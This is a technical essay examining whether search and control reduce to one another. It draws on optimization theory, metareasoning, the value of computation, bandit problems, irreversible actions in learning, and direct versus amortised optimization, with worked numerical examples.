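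The minimum may also move during the search, for example by alternating between 8 and 6 at successive steps. Gradient descent with α = 0.05 then settles into a cycle, at 6.67 whenever the minimum is at 8 and at 7.33 whenever it is at 6. Its error is always 1.33, worse than the error of 1 from staying at 7, because each correction takes effect just after the minimum has moved away. An algorithm can avoid this problem by keeping separate running totals for odd and even steps. Each total uses only the gradients from its own steps, so its error halves with each update and approaches zero.

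The two totals model something that alternates. *Convex Synthesis of First-Order Methods for Time-Varying Smooth Strongly Convex Optimization* (Van Scoy and Bianchin, 2026) proves that exact tracking requires such a model. It assumes that the minimum's movement comes from a known linear process that neither dies out nor grows without limit. A linear algorithm that starts close enough then exactly tracks the minimum of every function in the paper's class if and only if the loop is stable and the algorithm contains a model of every frequency in the movement. The algorithm must also model multiples and combinations of these frequencies, because a nonlinear gradient can create them.

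Ordinary algorithms lack these models, and acceleration can worsen their performance. Van Scoy and Bianchin compared gradient descent with the triple momentum method, an accelerated algorithm, on simulated problems with a moving minimum. As the movement became more complex, the accelerated method did worse relative to gradient descent.

In most of these results, the plant is a fixed gradient function. It returns the same slope for the same candidate regardless of what came before, so all the memory in the loop is in the algorithm. A heated room, by contrast, stores heat, so its temperature depends on what the heater did earlier.

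Bianchin and Van Scoy (2025), in *Feedback Optimization of Dynamical Systems in Time-Varying Environments*, study a controller that has to bring a physical system, such as a two-wheeled balancing robot, to the operating point that minimizes an objective function, while disturbances it cannot measure keep changing that point. Each value the controller tries is an action the system carries out, so the search and the control are the same process. Here too, exact tracking is possible only if the controller contains a model of how the disturbance varies. Earlier methods of this kind, whose only such model is an integrator, are exact only when the disturbance is constant.

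For gradient methods, "search is control" is more than a redescription, because it rules out some algorithms, as Kalman's test rules out some feedback laws, and predicts how others will fail. But the theorems by Miller and colleagues and by Van Scoy and Bianchin cover only linear algorithms with fixed parameters, which excludes even Grimmer's cycles of changing step sizes. Bianchin and Van Scoy allow nonlinear plants and a broader class of algorithms, but these still have to bring a gradient to zero. A claim about all searches must also cover those that use no gradients.

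### Searches without steering

The earlier program that scored the whole numbers from 0 to 10 in order and printed the best is a search by any ordinary standard. So is a program that draws candidates independently at random and keeps the best. Neither uses the scores to choose what to evaluate next. Replacing every score with a meaningless number would change the final output but not the candidates evaluated, provided the second program used the same random numbers. In gradient descent, by contrast, a false gradient changes the next candidate and usually every candidate after it.

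Random sampling can still work well. The best of 300 random candidates has a 95% chance of being in the top 1% of all candidates. Steering matters more when the target is small. Gradient descent with α = 0.05 takes ten steps to get from x = 15 to within 0.01 of the minimum at x = 7, while random sampling between 0 and 20 needs about 3,000 candidates for a 95% chance of getting that close.

RandOpt, a recent method for training language models, is a search of this kind. It adds random noise to the weights of many copies of a model, tests the copies on a task and keeps the best few. No copy depends on another's score, so a cluster of computers can test them all at once. The blog post *Iterative RandOpt* describes a version with a loop. After each round, this version combines the best copies, trains a single model to imitate the combination, and starts the next round from that model, so the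 scores from one round affect which copies are tested in the next. Starting from OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, it reached 92.9% on a set of school mathematics problems, more than several standard training methods achieved with the same amount of computing.

The program keeps a record of the best candidate so far and replaces it when a new candidate scores higher. This isn't feedback, although it looks like a response to an error and someone who holds that all search is control might cite it. Feedback requires the response to affect what the process senses next, and the record has no effect on the next candidate or its score. A maximum thermometer likewise keeps the day's highest temperature without affecting the weather.

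A controller, as defined at the start, acts in response to what it senses, so an unsteered search is not a controller. Another possible defence is to describe the search as having a feedback law that ignores its input, but one could equally describe a timer that turns on the heating at seven every morning as a thermostat that ignores the temperature.

A search that stops at the first good enough candidate uses its scores only to decide whether to continue. More sophisticated searches use them to estimate which evaluation would be most valuable next. Exhaustive enumeration involves neither decision, because the number and order of its evaluations are fixed, so it remains a counterexample to the claim that all search is control.

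### Flint's optimizing systems

A broader concept might still cover these searches. In 2020 the researcher Alex Flint defined an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad set of starting states, which he calls the basin of attraction, into a much smaller set of target states, even when disturbed along the way.

One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent. If someone nudges its estimate during the run, it will still converge to the right answer. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also qualifies, as does a team of builders who replace any wall that a vandal knocks down overnight. A satellite does not, because after a push it stays in its new orbit.

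Flint's definition applies to a whole physical system and does not require one part to steer another. It therefore covers random sampling that continues indefinitely. Whatever candidate the record contains at the start, better ones will replace it until the record is close to the best possible. The same happens if someone overwrites the record with a poor candidate. Writing in a false score that no candidate can beat would ruin the search permanently, but the definition requires resistance only to some kinds of disturbance.

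Enumeration is a less clear case. Suppose a program searches a list for the number closest to 7, and someone overwrites its record of the best number so far with 3 just after it has scored 7. If it makes only one pass, it will output 8, the best of the remaining numbers. It recovers fully only if it goes through the list again. A program that keeps cycling through the list is an optimizing system, but one that makes a single pass can correct only disturbances that come early enough.

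Dovetail, a research group that studies agents and optimization, avoids this complication with a variant of the definition. It counts a system as optimizing if its path goes up a given ordering of its states. If one orders the program's states by the best score found so far, an undisturbed single pass qualifies, because that score never falls.

However, a search that is an optimizing system is not necessarily a controller. The ball in the valley meets Flint's definition even though it has no sensor and no feedback law. The definition describes where a process ends up and how reliably it gets there, which can result from feedback, gravity or a long run of lucky draws.

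### A solver that does not iterate

John Wentworth raised a different problem, which is that some optimizers do not improve anything step by step. Multiplying out the earlier function gives 5x² − 70x + 245. A program can differentiate this to get 10x − 70, set the result to zero, and solve for x = 7, without an initial guess or a series of improving candidates. Wentworth objected that the problem of minimizing a function does not involve time, whereas Flint's definition requires a starting state and a path from it to the target.

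This solver does not evaluate several candidates, so it is not a search in the sense used here, and it is not a direct counterexample to the claim that all search is control. It is still a problem for any attempt to defend the claim by treating search and control as two forms of a more general process that flows towards a target. If optimization does not have to be such a process, Flint's definition excludes some cases of it.

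Flint's defenders can reply that the computer itself still follows a path. Before the program runs, the memory reserved for the answer may contain anything, and afterwards it contains 7. The possible initial contents form the basin of attraction, 7 is the target, and the solver moves the computer from one to the other.

But a program that writes the number 3 into memory also starts from any contents and ends in a single state. Wentworth pointed out that the argument would apply to every deterministic program that produces an output, and someone who had defended the reply accepted this. A larger memory even makes the program look more powerful, because the basin grows while the target remains a single state.

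One could try to exclude such programs by requiring resistance to disturbance. The algebraic solver resists very little. If someone changes the 70 to 50 during the calculation, it outputs 5, and if someone overwrites the answer after it finishes, nothing corrects it. Running the solver in an endless loop would restore the answer after every disturbance, but running the program that writes 3 in an endless loop would do the same.

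The defender could also point out that algebraic solvers often contain loops. To minimise x³ − 6x over positive numbers, a solver sets 3x² − 6 to zero and finds that x is the square root of 2, which a computer may well calculate by repeated approximation. That loop is a feedback process, though the solver for 5x² − 70x + 245 doesn't need one. But the loop reduces the difference between x² and 2 and never evaluates x³ − 6x, so it controls one step of the calculation, not a search for the function's minimum.

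The reply therefore saves Flint's definition only by making it trivial. The path through the computer's memory does not distinguish the solver from the program that writes 3. To tell them apart, one has to change the problem. If the minimum moves from 7 to 1 before the run, the solver outputs 1 and the other program still outputs 3. The solver's output therefore depends on the function, as do the outputs of enumeration and gradient descent. But a process uses feedback only if the result of one evaluation affects which candidate it evaluates next. Gradient descent meets this requirement at every step, enumeration in a fixed order never does, and the algebraic solver doesn't evaluate candidates at all.

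## Search as a series of decisions about what to evaluate next

A search can use its results to choose what to evaluate next, even without a gradient. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski says a powerful search algorithm has "controller-style smarts" because it does this well. Each choice matters because every evaluation uses processing power that the search cannot get back. Within the problem of finding a good candidate, the controller's task is to find it quickly.

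How much of this skill a search needs depends on how many candidates it can evaluate. If a program can evaluate every candidate, it can output the best. If it can't evaluate any, it has to output a single candidate based on whatever else it knows, which Demski regards as pure control. Chess lies somewhere in between. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, point out that the computer Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions a second to beat Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5, while Kasparov played almost as well evaluating about three a second.

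### The value of a computation

Suppose a program has to choose between two options. Option A is worth 0.5. Option B is worth 0.9 with probability 0.4 and 0.3 otherwise, an average of 0.54, so the program should take B if it chooses now. If it first checks what B is worth, it will take B when the value is 0.9 and A when it is 0.3, for an average payoff of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66. Checking therefore raises the average payoff by 0.12, before subtracting anything for the check itself. The program should check if that subtracts 0.05 from the payoff, but take B without checking if it subtracts 0.15.

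This 0.12 is the value of computation, the expected improvement in the final decision from one more evaluation. It depends on the alternatives as well as the check. If A were worth only 0.2, the same check would reveal as much about B but would be worth nothing, because B would be the better option whatever the result. Checking a third option that is certain to be worth less than 0.5 is also worth nothing, however uncertain its exact value.

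Ronald Howard developed the theory of the value of information in 1966, and two years later James Matheson applied it to a decision-maker's own computations. The statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using the idea to control search in chess. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it into a theory of metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason, in *Do the Right Thing* (1991) and applied the theory to the board game Othello.

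*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) models the problem as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a series of choices with uncertain results. At each step, the program either runs another computation, which incurs a penalty, or stops and takes the option that now looks best, receiving that option's expected value.

### Tuisov's decision process

*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) uses the same kind of model to describe search algorithms in general. Some facts, such as the length of each possible route, are unknown at the start, and the search has to output a decision. A loss measures how bad that decision is, for example how much longer the chosen route is than the shortest one. The state is the record H of all computations performed so far and their results. The actions are the computations available at that point, plus stopping.

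A computation c costs λτ(c), where τ(c) is the amount of time or other resource it uses and λ is the price per unit. If the search stops, it makes the decision with the lowest expected loss given the record, and R(H) is that expected loss. Let V(H) be the lowest total of future costs and final loss that the search can expect from H onwards. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of each state by the values of the states that can follow it:

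V(H) = min { R(H), min_c [ λτ(c) + E V(H + (c, Y)) ] }.

Here Y is the result of computation c, and E averages over its possible values. The search should compare the loss from stopping now with the penalty for running the best next computation plus the expected penalties and loss afterwards. If the loss from stopping is smaller, it stops. Otherwise it runs the computation, adds the result to the record and repeats the comparison.

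In the example, stopping at once means taking B, which has a 0.6 probability of being 0.2 worse than A, so R(H) is 0.12. No loss remains after the check, so the total loss from checking is just the penalty for making the check. Checking is therefore better than stopping if the penalty is 0.05, but worse if it is 0.15.

Tuisov also gives a version for a fixed budget, where the search may compute until the budget runs out, and one for exact algorithms. An exact algorithm may stop only when its record is enough to prove that some decision is best, and it must reach that proof with as little computation as possible.

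### Looking more than one step ahead

The Bellman equation accounts for what a computation makes possible later. Suppose that checking B requires loading a file and then reading it, with a penalty of 0.05 for each step. Loading the file reveals nothing, so a myopic rule, which values each computation as if it were the last, stops at once. Under the Bellman equation, both steps are worthwhile because their combined benefit of 0.12 exceeds their total penalty of 0.10. Hay and colleagues prove that the myopic rule never continues when the optimal policy would stop, so any mistake it makes about stopping is to stop too early.

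Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, give an example in which a player chooses between a room with two boxes of money and a room with five, then takes one box from the chosen room. The rooms are equally good if the player has to pick a box blindly, but the room with five is better if the player can look inside the boxes after choosing a room. For instance, if each box has an even chance of holding $100 or nothing, the two-box room is worth $75 and the five-box room about $97 to a player who can look. A search that values a branch by the average of what lies below it would rate the two rooms equally.

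Hay and colleagues show that the optimal policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If the program could only run noisy checks on B at 0.05 each, and perfect information were worth 0.12, the limit would be an average of 2.4 checks.

On a particular run, however, the number can be much higher. In one of their examples, a program compares an option that succeeds half the time with another that succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time. The program learns about the second option by simulating it, and one success and one failure together leave it as uncertain as before. If the penalty for each simulation is small enough, the optimal policy continues as long as the numbers of successes and failures differ by at most one. Over a long run of alternating results, the total penalty can therefore exceed what the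 decision was worth, even though the program was right to continue each time.

A search might instead choose whichever computation reduces uncertainty most. Tuisov proves that this rule can perform arbitrarily badly. Suppose a program has to answer two yes-or-no questions and can check one of the answers first. The first answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and getting it wrong incurs a loss of 0.01. The second is yes with probability 0.1, and getting it wrong incurs a loss of 1. Checking the first answer provides one bit of information, while checking the second provides about 0.47 bits. But checking the second reduces the expected loss by 0.1, twenty times the reduction of 0.005 from checking the first.

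### Bandits, tree search and weighted A*

Tuisov shows how three familiar kinds of search fit the model. The simplest is a pure-exploration bandit problem, in which a program samples several options with unknown average payoffs and then recommends one. Each sample is a computation, and only the recommendation counts. The available computations normally stay the same, so a rule that looks only one sample ahead can work well.

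Monte Carlo tree search, which many Go-playing programs use, is more complicated. A computation is typically a simulated game that passes through a tree of possible moves, and the final decision is which move to play. Each simulation changes the estimates for the positions on its path and can add new positions to the tree, which gives the search more computations to choose from.

The best-known rule for directing the simulations, UCT, gives each move in a position the score

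Q + √(κ log N / 2n),

where Q is the move's average result so far, n is the number of simulations that tried it, N is the number that reached the position, and κ is a constant. For example, suppose that 80 of 100 simulations tried one move, with an average result of 0.6, and 20 tried another, with an average of 0.5. With κ = 1 the scores are about 0.77 and 0.84, so the next simulation tries the second move.

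Tuisov derives this formula from the value of computation through three approximations. The first is to treat each simulation as the last. The second is to consider only how the simulation might change the best choice in the current position, ignoring whether this would affect the move finally played. The third is to replace the expected benefit with an optimistic estimate of how good each move might be.

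UCT uses a formula from bandit problems, in which every trial earns a real payoff. Hay and colleagues object that a simulated defeat does no harm, so the formula makes UCT avoid moves with poor results more than it should. The formula also has no stopping condition. Rules they derived from the value of computation outperformed the bandit formula on a wide range of one-shot decisions and in Go.

They also show that search in general has no index rule like the one that is optimal for a classic type of bandit problem. That rule computes an index for each option from that option's own results, then tries the option with the highest index. In their example, the first option is worth 1.5 or −1.5 and the second is worth 1.75 or 0.25, with even chances in both cases. The third has a known value, and checking either of the others subtracts 0.2 from the total value.

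| Value of the third option | Expected result from stopping now | From checking the first option first | From checking the second option first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.20 |

The best first check depends on the third option, even though there is nothing left to learn about that option. A score computed for each option separately cannot produce this reversal.

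Weighted A* looks for a short route through a network. For each place it has found but not yet explored, it computes g + wh, where g is the length of the known route to that place, h is the estimated distance remaining, and w is a weight. It then explores the place with the lowest total. If one place has g = 4 and h = 5 and another has g = 1 and h = 7, the totals are 9 and 8 with w = 1, so the algorithm explores the second. With w = 2, the totals are 14 and 15, so it explores the first.

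Tuisov proves that this order maximises an approximate value of computation. The proof assumes that the search already has a complete route, that exploring a place reveals the best route through it, and that every exploration costs the same. It also assumes that the length of the best route through each place is g + wh plus an error that follows the same probability distribution everywhere. Under these assumptions, exploring the place with the lowest g + wh gives the largest expected improvement on the route already found.

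With w = 1 the algorithm is ordinary A*, and there is a second reason to evaluate the place with the lowest g + h first. If h never overestimates the remaining distance, no route through a place can be shorter than its g + h. The search can therefore stop once its best route is no longer than the lowest g + h on the frontier, because this proves that no shorter route exists.

### What the representation covers

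One can write any finite procedure as a policy for such a decision process, as long as only its final output and the computing resources it uses matter. Its operations become the computations, its transcript becomes the record, and its program becomes the policy. Tuisov says this observation is intentionally "not a theorem-level contribution" and only marks the framework's boundary.

Even fixed-order enumeration, which uses no feedback, is inside that boundary. This version of "search is control" is more general than the one for gradient methods because it requires less.

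Any search can be represented as a series of decisions about what to evaluate next, just as one can write a score for any feedback law. A substantive claim therefore has to add something, such as that the search is optimal for a particular loss, evaluation penalty and set of beliefs. That claim can be false. For example, a program that takes B without checking first is not optimal if the penalty for the check is 0.05. But an analyst who may set the penalty after watching the program can claim it was 0.15, which would make the program optimal. One therefore has to fix the loss, penalty and beliefs on independent grounds, as with the cost function in inverse optimal control.

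Tuisov does not count a procedure as search if an intermediate step changes the world or earns a reward. This excludes a gambler who plays slot machines with real money, because each pull wins or loses money as well as providing information. Demski classes the gambler's problem as control for this reason. A program that simulates the machines before recommending one still counts as search.

The framework also doesn't cover searches that act while still deliberating. *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution* is about such programs, which must decide when to act and how many steps of the current plan to commit to. For most existing algorithms, designers make these choices in advance. One algorithm always commits to a single action, and others always commit to the whole path to the most promising place they have found.

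### Searching for how to search

The Bellman equation describes an ideal search, but Tuisov notes that solving it is generally as hard as solving the original search problem. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, observe that choosing which computations to run is often harder than solving the problem itself.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, illustrate the choice of what to evaluate next with a robot that can dig at one of three sites. The first site has a 1/8 chance of containing gold, worth 5. The second has a 1/2 chance of containing silver, worth 3, and the third has a 1/2 chance of containing copper, worth 2. Finding nothing is worth 0 and not digging is worth 1. The robot has five units of time for tests. The silver test takes three units, and the gold and copper tests take two each. Only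 the gold test can be wrong.

The best plan is to test for silver first. If the test is positive, the robot should test for gold, since copper could not give a better result than silver. If it is negative, the robot should test for copper. This plan has an expected result of about 2.28, compared with 1.5 for digging at the silver site without testing.

With three sites, one can find the plan by hand. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that choosing the first test is NP-hard in general, even when each option has at most one test with two possible results and every final value is −1, 0 or 1. An efficient method for all such cases would also solve many problems that have no known efficient solution. Choosing tests to identify the state of the world can be even harder.

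A program could choose what to evaluate by running another search, which would estimate the value of each possible evaluation and pick the best, but this second search also takes computation. In the two-option example, checking B raises the expected result from 0.54 to 0.61, after subtracting 0.05 for the check. If working out that the check is worthwhile subtracts another 0.08, the expected result falls to 0.53, and the program would have done better to take B immediately. It could first consider whether the working-out is worthwhile, but that would also take computation, and so on.

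*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) expresses this regress in symbols. A program that accounts for its own effort maximises U − C instead of U, where U is the utility of a policy and C is a penalty for the computation needed to evaluate it. But evaluating U − C also takes computation, which requires a further penalty C′. Each new level adds another penalty and is typically harder to solve than the one below. Sezener and Dayan avoid an extra level by choosing simulations one at a time instead of searching over sequences of future simulations.

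Economists and philosophers have usually asked what could make it rational to stop the regress. Lin (2014) points out in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* that people do stop it at some finite level in daily life. Thorstad (2022) illustrates the regress in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* with the example of deciding how much to save for retirement, then how to make that decision, then how to choose a way of making it.

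One popular answer is to accept the first option that is good enough. Thorstad objects that one can still deliberate about what counts as good enough and in what order to consider the options. He proposes judging each level of deliberation separately. It may then be rational to do no twelfth-order deliberation at all, because the effort of any kind would outweigh its benefit.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, approaches the regress mathematically. He starts with a set of actions, adds every way of thinking about which action to take, then every way of thinking about those, and so on. He proves that this sequence, if extended beyond all finite levels, reaches a set that already contains every way of thinking about its own members. An economist can then assume without contradiction that the agent chooses whatever looks best to it from this set. Lipman stresses that the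 economist goes through the sequence and the agent does not have to.

These answers explain why stopping could be justified, but a more basic problem is how a program can start. If it had to select every computation by searching, it could never begin, because the search itself consists of computations. At some level it has to take a step that it did not select by searching.

### Where the regress stops

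Practical search algorithms usually stop the regress at the first level. UCT and weighted A* choose each simulation or exploration by applying a formula to the record of the search so far, without searching through its possible consequences. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) calls the regress of deciding when to stop thinking "Hamlet's problem" and proposes avoiding it by accepting imperfect choices at the highest level. Good strategies are distinguished from bad ones in advance.

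Callaway and colleagues show how a search can produce such a rule. Their formula estimates the value of a computation by taking a weighted average of three quantities and subtracting a weighted cost. The three quantities are the computation's myopic value, the value of perfect information about everything, and the value of perfect information about the facts relevant to that computation. In the earlier case where checking B takes two steps, loading the file has a myopic value of 0, while perfect information is worth 0.12. With equal weights on these two values, the average is 0.06, which is more than the cost of 0.05, so the program correctly loads the file.

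In one test, a program had to decide when to stop gathering evidence and make a prediction. Callaway and colleagues ran 500 rounds of optimisation to find good weights for the formula that makes this decision, testing each round's weights on 2,500 simulated decisions. The resulting rule scored at most 5.2% below the optimal policy for every evidence-gathering penalty they tried, and about 20% above the myopic rule on average. Finding the weights took over a million simulated decisions, but a program that uses them only has to evaluate the formula.

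Russell and Subramanian generalise this approach by judging whole programs instead of single deliberations. They call a program bounded-optimal if it does as well in its environment as any program that the same machine could run. Design time does not count against each decision, so a designer might spend a month choosing a rule that runs in a millisecond. Evolution can also do this design work. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) notes that the optimisation behind a way of reasoning may happen offline, through evolution or development, or online in the agent itself.

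One could conclude that control is more basic than search. Every search needs a way to choose what to evaluate next, and at some level that choice must be made without another search. If the choice depends on the results so far, the rule for making it is a feedback law. Control does not always need search, since Watt's governor regulates an engine without searching.

However, although every search needs a fixed procedure at its lowest level, that procedure does not have to be a feedback law. It can be an enumeration in a fixed order, which needs no further search either. The procedure can even contain a small search. UCT, for example, scores every move in a position and picks the one with the highest score. The regress ends there because the program scores all the moves and never has to decide which one to score next.

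The regress does show that two claims about mechanisms cannot both be true: that every controller works by searching over its possible actions, and that every search works by controlling its own evaluations. If both were true, a thermostat would contain a search over "on" and "off". That search would contain a controller that chose which action to evaluate next, and the controller would contain another search over possible evaluations, without end. No finite machine has room for all these parts, so the two claims would conflict even without the governor and fixed-order enumeration as counterexamples.

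## What each reduction leaves out

The two reductions are compatible as redescriptions. One can describe a thermostat as a search over heater settings, and a search program as a controller of its own evaluations, without getting any output wrong. But both descriptions leave out details that matter for building or judging the process. Describing a search as control omits that it can usually examine and discard bad candidates without harm, and describing a controller as a search omits whether and when anyone compared its actions.

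### Two ways to spend 100 pulls

Suppose a program faces two slot machines. Machine A pays out on 60% of pulls and machine B on 40%, but the program does not know this. It has 100 pulls and then must name the better machine. Statisticians call this a two-armed bandit problem.

One strategy, the even split, pulls each machine 50 times and names the one that paid out more often. Another, early commitment, pulls each machine ten times, uses the remaining 80 pulls on whichever did better, and names that machine regardless of the later results. Both settle ties with a coin toss.

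| Strategy | Expected payouts | Loss compared with always pulling A | Chance of naming the wrong machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50 | 10 | 2.2% |
| Early commitment | 55 | 5 | 18.6% |

The even split loses 0.2 payouts on each of its 50 pulls of B. Early commitment loses 2 payouts in total on its ten trial pulls of B, and its 18.6% chance of spending the other 80 pulls on B adds about 3 to the expected loss.

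Terminal evaluation judges a process only by its final output and the computation it requires. By that standard the even split is the better search, because its error rate is 2.2%, compared with 18.6% for early commitment. Running evaluation judges a process by the results of every step, so the lost payouts count and early commitment is the better controller. If the program only simulates the machines, a losing pull takes no more computing time than a winning one, and the even split is the obvious choice. A gambler with real money and exactly 100 pulls should prefer early commitment. If the gambler will keep playing the named machine afterwards, the even split makes up for its extra losses after about 150 more pulls.

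Demski classes the bandit problem as control because the gambler keeps every win and loss, so every pull involves a choice between trying an uncertain machine and staying with the one that looks best so far. The problem does resemble search in some ways, since both machines are available at every pull and earlier pulls do not change how good later ones will be.

*Pure Exploration in Finitely-Armed and Continuous-Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) illustrates the difference with two kinds of trial. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, the subjects are patients who need a cure, so every wrong treatment does damage. A company testing skin cream formulas mainly cares about the formula it eventually sells.

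They prove that the smaller the total loss a strategy guarantees over its trials, the larger the expected loss from its final recommendation must be. When a strategy has the lowest possible total loss, the number of times it tries inferior options grows only with the logarithm of the total number of trials. Its recommendation then improves much more slowly than it would if every option received a fixed share of the trials. As *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (2026) recounts, later work showed that no single algorithm achieves the best possible rates for both total loss and the final recommendation.

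The theorem applies to three or more options and to large numbers of trials, so it does not cover the two slot machines. Bubeck and colleagues found that with a moderate number of trials, strategies designed for gamblers can give better recommendations than an even split. This makes sense when there are many options, because an even split of 100 pulls among 50 machines tries each machine only twice, while a gambler's strategy returns to the promising ones. A good search also has to use its results so far, but it should usually give doubtful candidates more trials than a gambler would.

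One can still describe the even split as control if every evaluation is assigned the same penalty, whatever its result. Overlooking this condition can lead to using a rule designed for gambling, where each result counts, in a search, as UCT does. Bubeck and colleagues say this problem prompted their work.

### Actions that cannot be undone

A gambler who pulls the wrong lever loses one payout, but some actions have permanent effects. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call the simplest case the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of an agent's two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has no way to tell which is which, so no strategy can guarantee a good result.

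The problem becomes trivial for anyone with a reset button or the teleporter from *Control vs Selection*, because they can try one action, look at the result, then go back and choose. Trying the bad action wastes only one evaluation.

According to Plaut and colleagues, nearly all of learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any error, which allows its algorithms to try every possible behaviour. They drop this assumption and give the agent a mentor, who demonstrates what to do when the agent asks for help in an unfamiliar situation. If what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, and some standard assumptions hold, both its average shortfall compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help go to zero over time. The mentor provides the information that a search would get by trying a bad action and resetting.

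In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) studies an agent that has no mentor and may decline to act. Declining always gives a reward of 0, while acting gives at most 1 and can lose any amount. If every situation is far from anything the agent knows, it has no safe way to find out where acting would bring a positive reward, and no algorithm can make its average shortfall shrink to zero.

Irreversible actions also make it risky to judge a controller by averaging over fresh starts, as a search in a simulator might. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a robot that earns 100 points per delivery, minus one point for each time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the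 safe route 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route has only about a 50% chance of surviving 69 trips. Its expected lifetime total is 8,910 points, which a robot on the safe route exceeds on its 112th trip.

In this example, calculating the expected total over a long enough period gives the right answer. Another example from Baumann and colleagues shows that even a correct expected total can be a poor guide to a single path. A player bets everything on each toss of a fair coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. A player who starts with 100 has 225, 90, 90 or 36 after two tosses, with equal probability. The average is 110.25, yet three of the four outcomes are losses, and after many tosses almost every player has close to nothing. A search that could run all four paths and keep the best would end with 225, but the player gets only one path.

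### Knowing the answer in advance

The opposite reduction, of control to search, also has a gap. Demski's post described pure control as what remains of a search that cannot evaluate any candidates. One commenter on the post replied that this was backwards, and that people search when they cannot derive a control law.

The commenter's example is a hot tub at 60°F that its owner wants at 102°F. The heater could follow a vast number of on-off sequences, but none is better than leaving it on while the water is too cold and off while it is too hot, so there is nothing to search for. The commenter compared the difference between search and control to the difference in calculus between adding up many thin slices under a curve and working out the exact formula.

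A derivation of this kind can rule out all the alternatives at once, without anyone having to list and score them. If the aim is to reach 102°F as soon as possible, any sequence that turns the heater off while the water is still cold gets there later. The hot tub's controller may therefore involve no search over heating sequences, either while it runs or when somebody designed it.

Demski agreed with most of this but objected to the idea that control deals with the known and search with the unknown. Search works best with a good model of the situation. Chess is the extreme case, since its rules are fully known and it has no randomness or hidden information. Someone who knows little about a situation can't build an optimal controller or set up a good search. Demski also saw no need to choose between the two, since each can contain the other.

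The commenter then refined the claim, saying that search over simulated outcomes is for people who are unsure how to do the mathematics. This version fits chess, where the rules determine the best moves but working them out is hard. It also fits the commenter's experience the day before with a motor-driven actuator that was overshooting its target. The commenter fixed it in about two minutes by trying different settings, because a proper derivation would have been tedious.

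Whether people derive a control law or search for one depends partly on which takes less effort. A derived law also depends on its assumptions. If electricity is cheaper at night and the owner is in no hurry, heating the tub at full power in the afternoon is no longer best, and someone has to derive or search for a new rule.

### Direct and amortised optimization

A comparison of actions can also happen long before the controller acts. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, describes this possibility. Direct optimization computes an answer for each case as it arises, as Monte Carlo tree search does for each position in a game. Amortised optimization learns a function from cases to answers. A designer collects many cases with good answers and trains the function to reproduce those answers, and afterwards the system only has to evaluate the function.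 Training takes a lot of computation, but that computation is spread over every later use.

For example, a language model can generate many replies to a question and return the one that a scoring program rates highest. Alternatively, engineers can train the model with the same scoring program until its first reply usually scores well. Only the system that generates many replies compares them while answering.

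A chess program that searches needs only the rules and enough computing time, while an amortised program has to learn from millions of games. Extra computing time lets the searching program look further ahead, whereas it lets the amortised program fit its examples more closely, which does not help with a problem that none of the examples shows how to solve. Many systems therefore combine search with amortisation. AlphaGo, for instance, uses a learned network to suggest moves and rate positions during its search.

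Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation" (April 2023) restates the distinction as a spectrum. A commenter on the post questioned how fundamental the distinction is, because a language model that always outputs its most probable next word is also picking the highest number from a list. The commenter also pointed out that a system can learn a direct optimization algorithm from data.

This second objection seems more serious, because it means that we can't tell how a system works just from how it was trained. Millidge accepted that an amortised system could contain a direct optimizer, but thought that powerful direct optimizers would be hard to fit into networks that run a fixed number of steps without recurrence. A commenter replied that nobody knows what a direct optimizer requires.

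The network experiments give the objection some support. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied compares routes, even though Millidge would class its training as amortised. That network is recurrent, so it does not contradict Millidge's guess. The chess network runs a fixed number of layers, but the evidence that it searches is weaker.

Millidge's distinction also doesn't clearly cover the hot tub, whose controller neither computes the best heating sequence from scratch nor was trained on examples of good ones. Describing a feedback law as an implicit search obscures whether it came from a past search, from examples or from a derivation.

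### A building with 100 rooms

A simple route-finding problem shows why it matters when the comparing happens. Suppose a cleaning robot works in a building with 100 rooms in a ring, numbered 0 to 99, each with a door to the next. The robot has to reach a given room by the shortest route.

A robot with a stored table looks up which way to go from its current room. The table needs 100 entries for one destination and 10,000 for all of them. A robot that searches instead needs to store only a map of the 100 doors. To get from room 30 to room 0, it explores the map outwards in both directions and examines about 60 rooms before it finds the destination. If it searches again in every room on the way, it examines about 930 in total, while the robot with the table makes 30 look-ups for the same trip.

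The same trade-off arises in navigation systems. *Approximate Distance Oracles with Improved Preprocessing Time* (2011) notes that a table of all distances in a road network gives instant answers but needs a huge amount of memory, while Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard search method, may have to explore the whole network to find one distance. Practical methods do part of the work in advance. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (2015) compares many of them, including one that takes only five times as long as a lookup in a complete table.

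Suppose the robot's destination changes from room 0 to room 40. The table for room 0 no longer helps. The complete table still works because the robot reads different entries, and the searching robot looks for room 40 on the same map.

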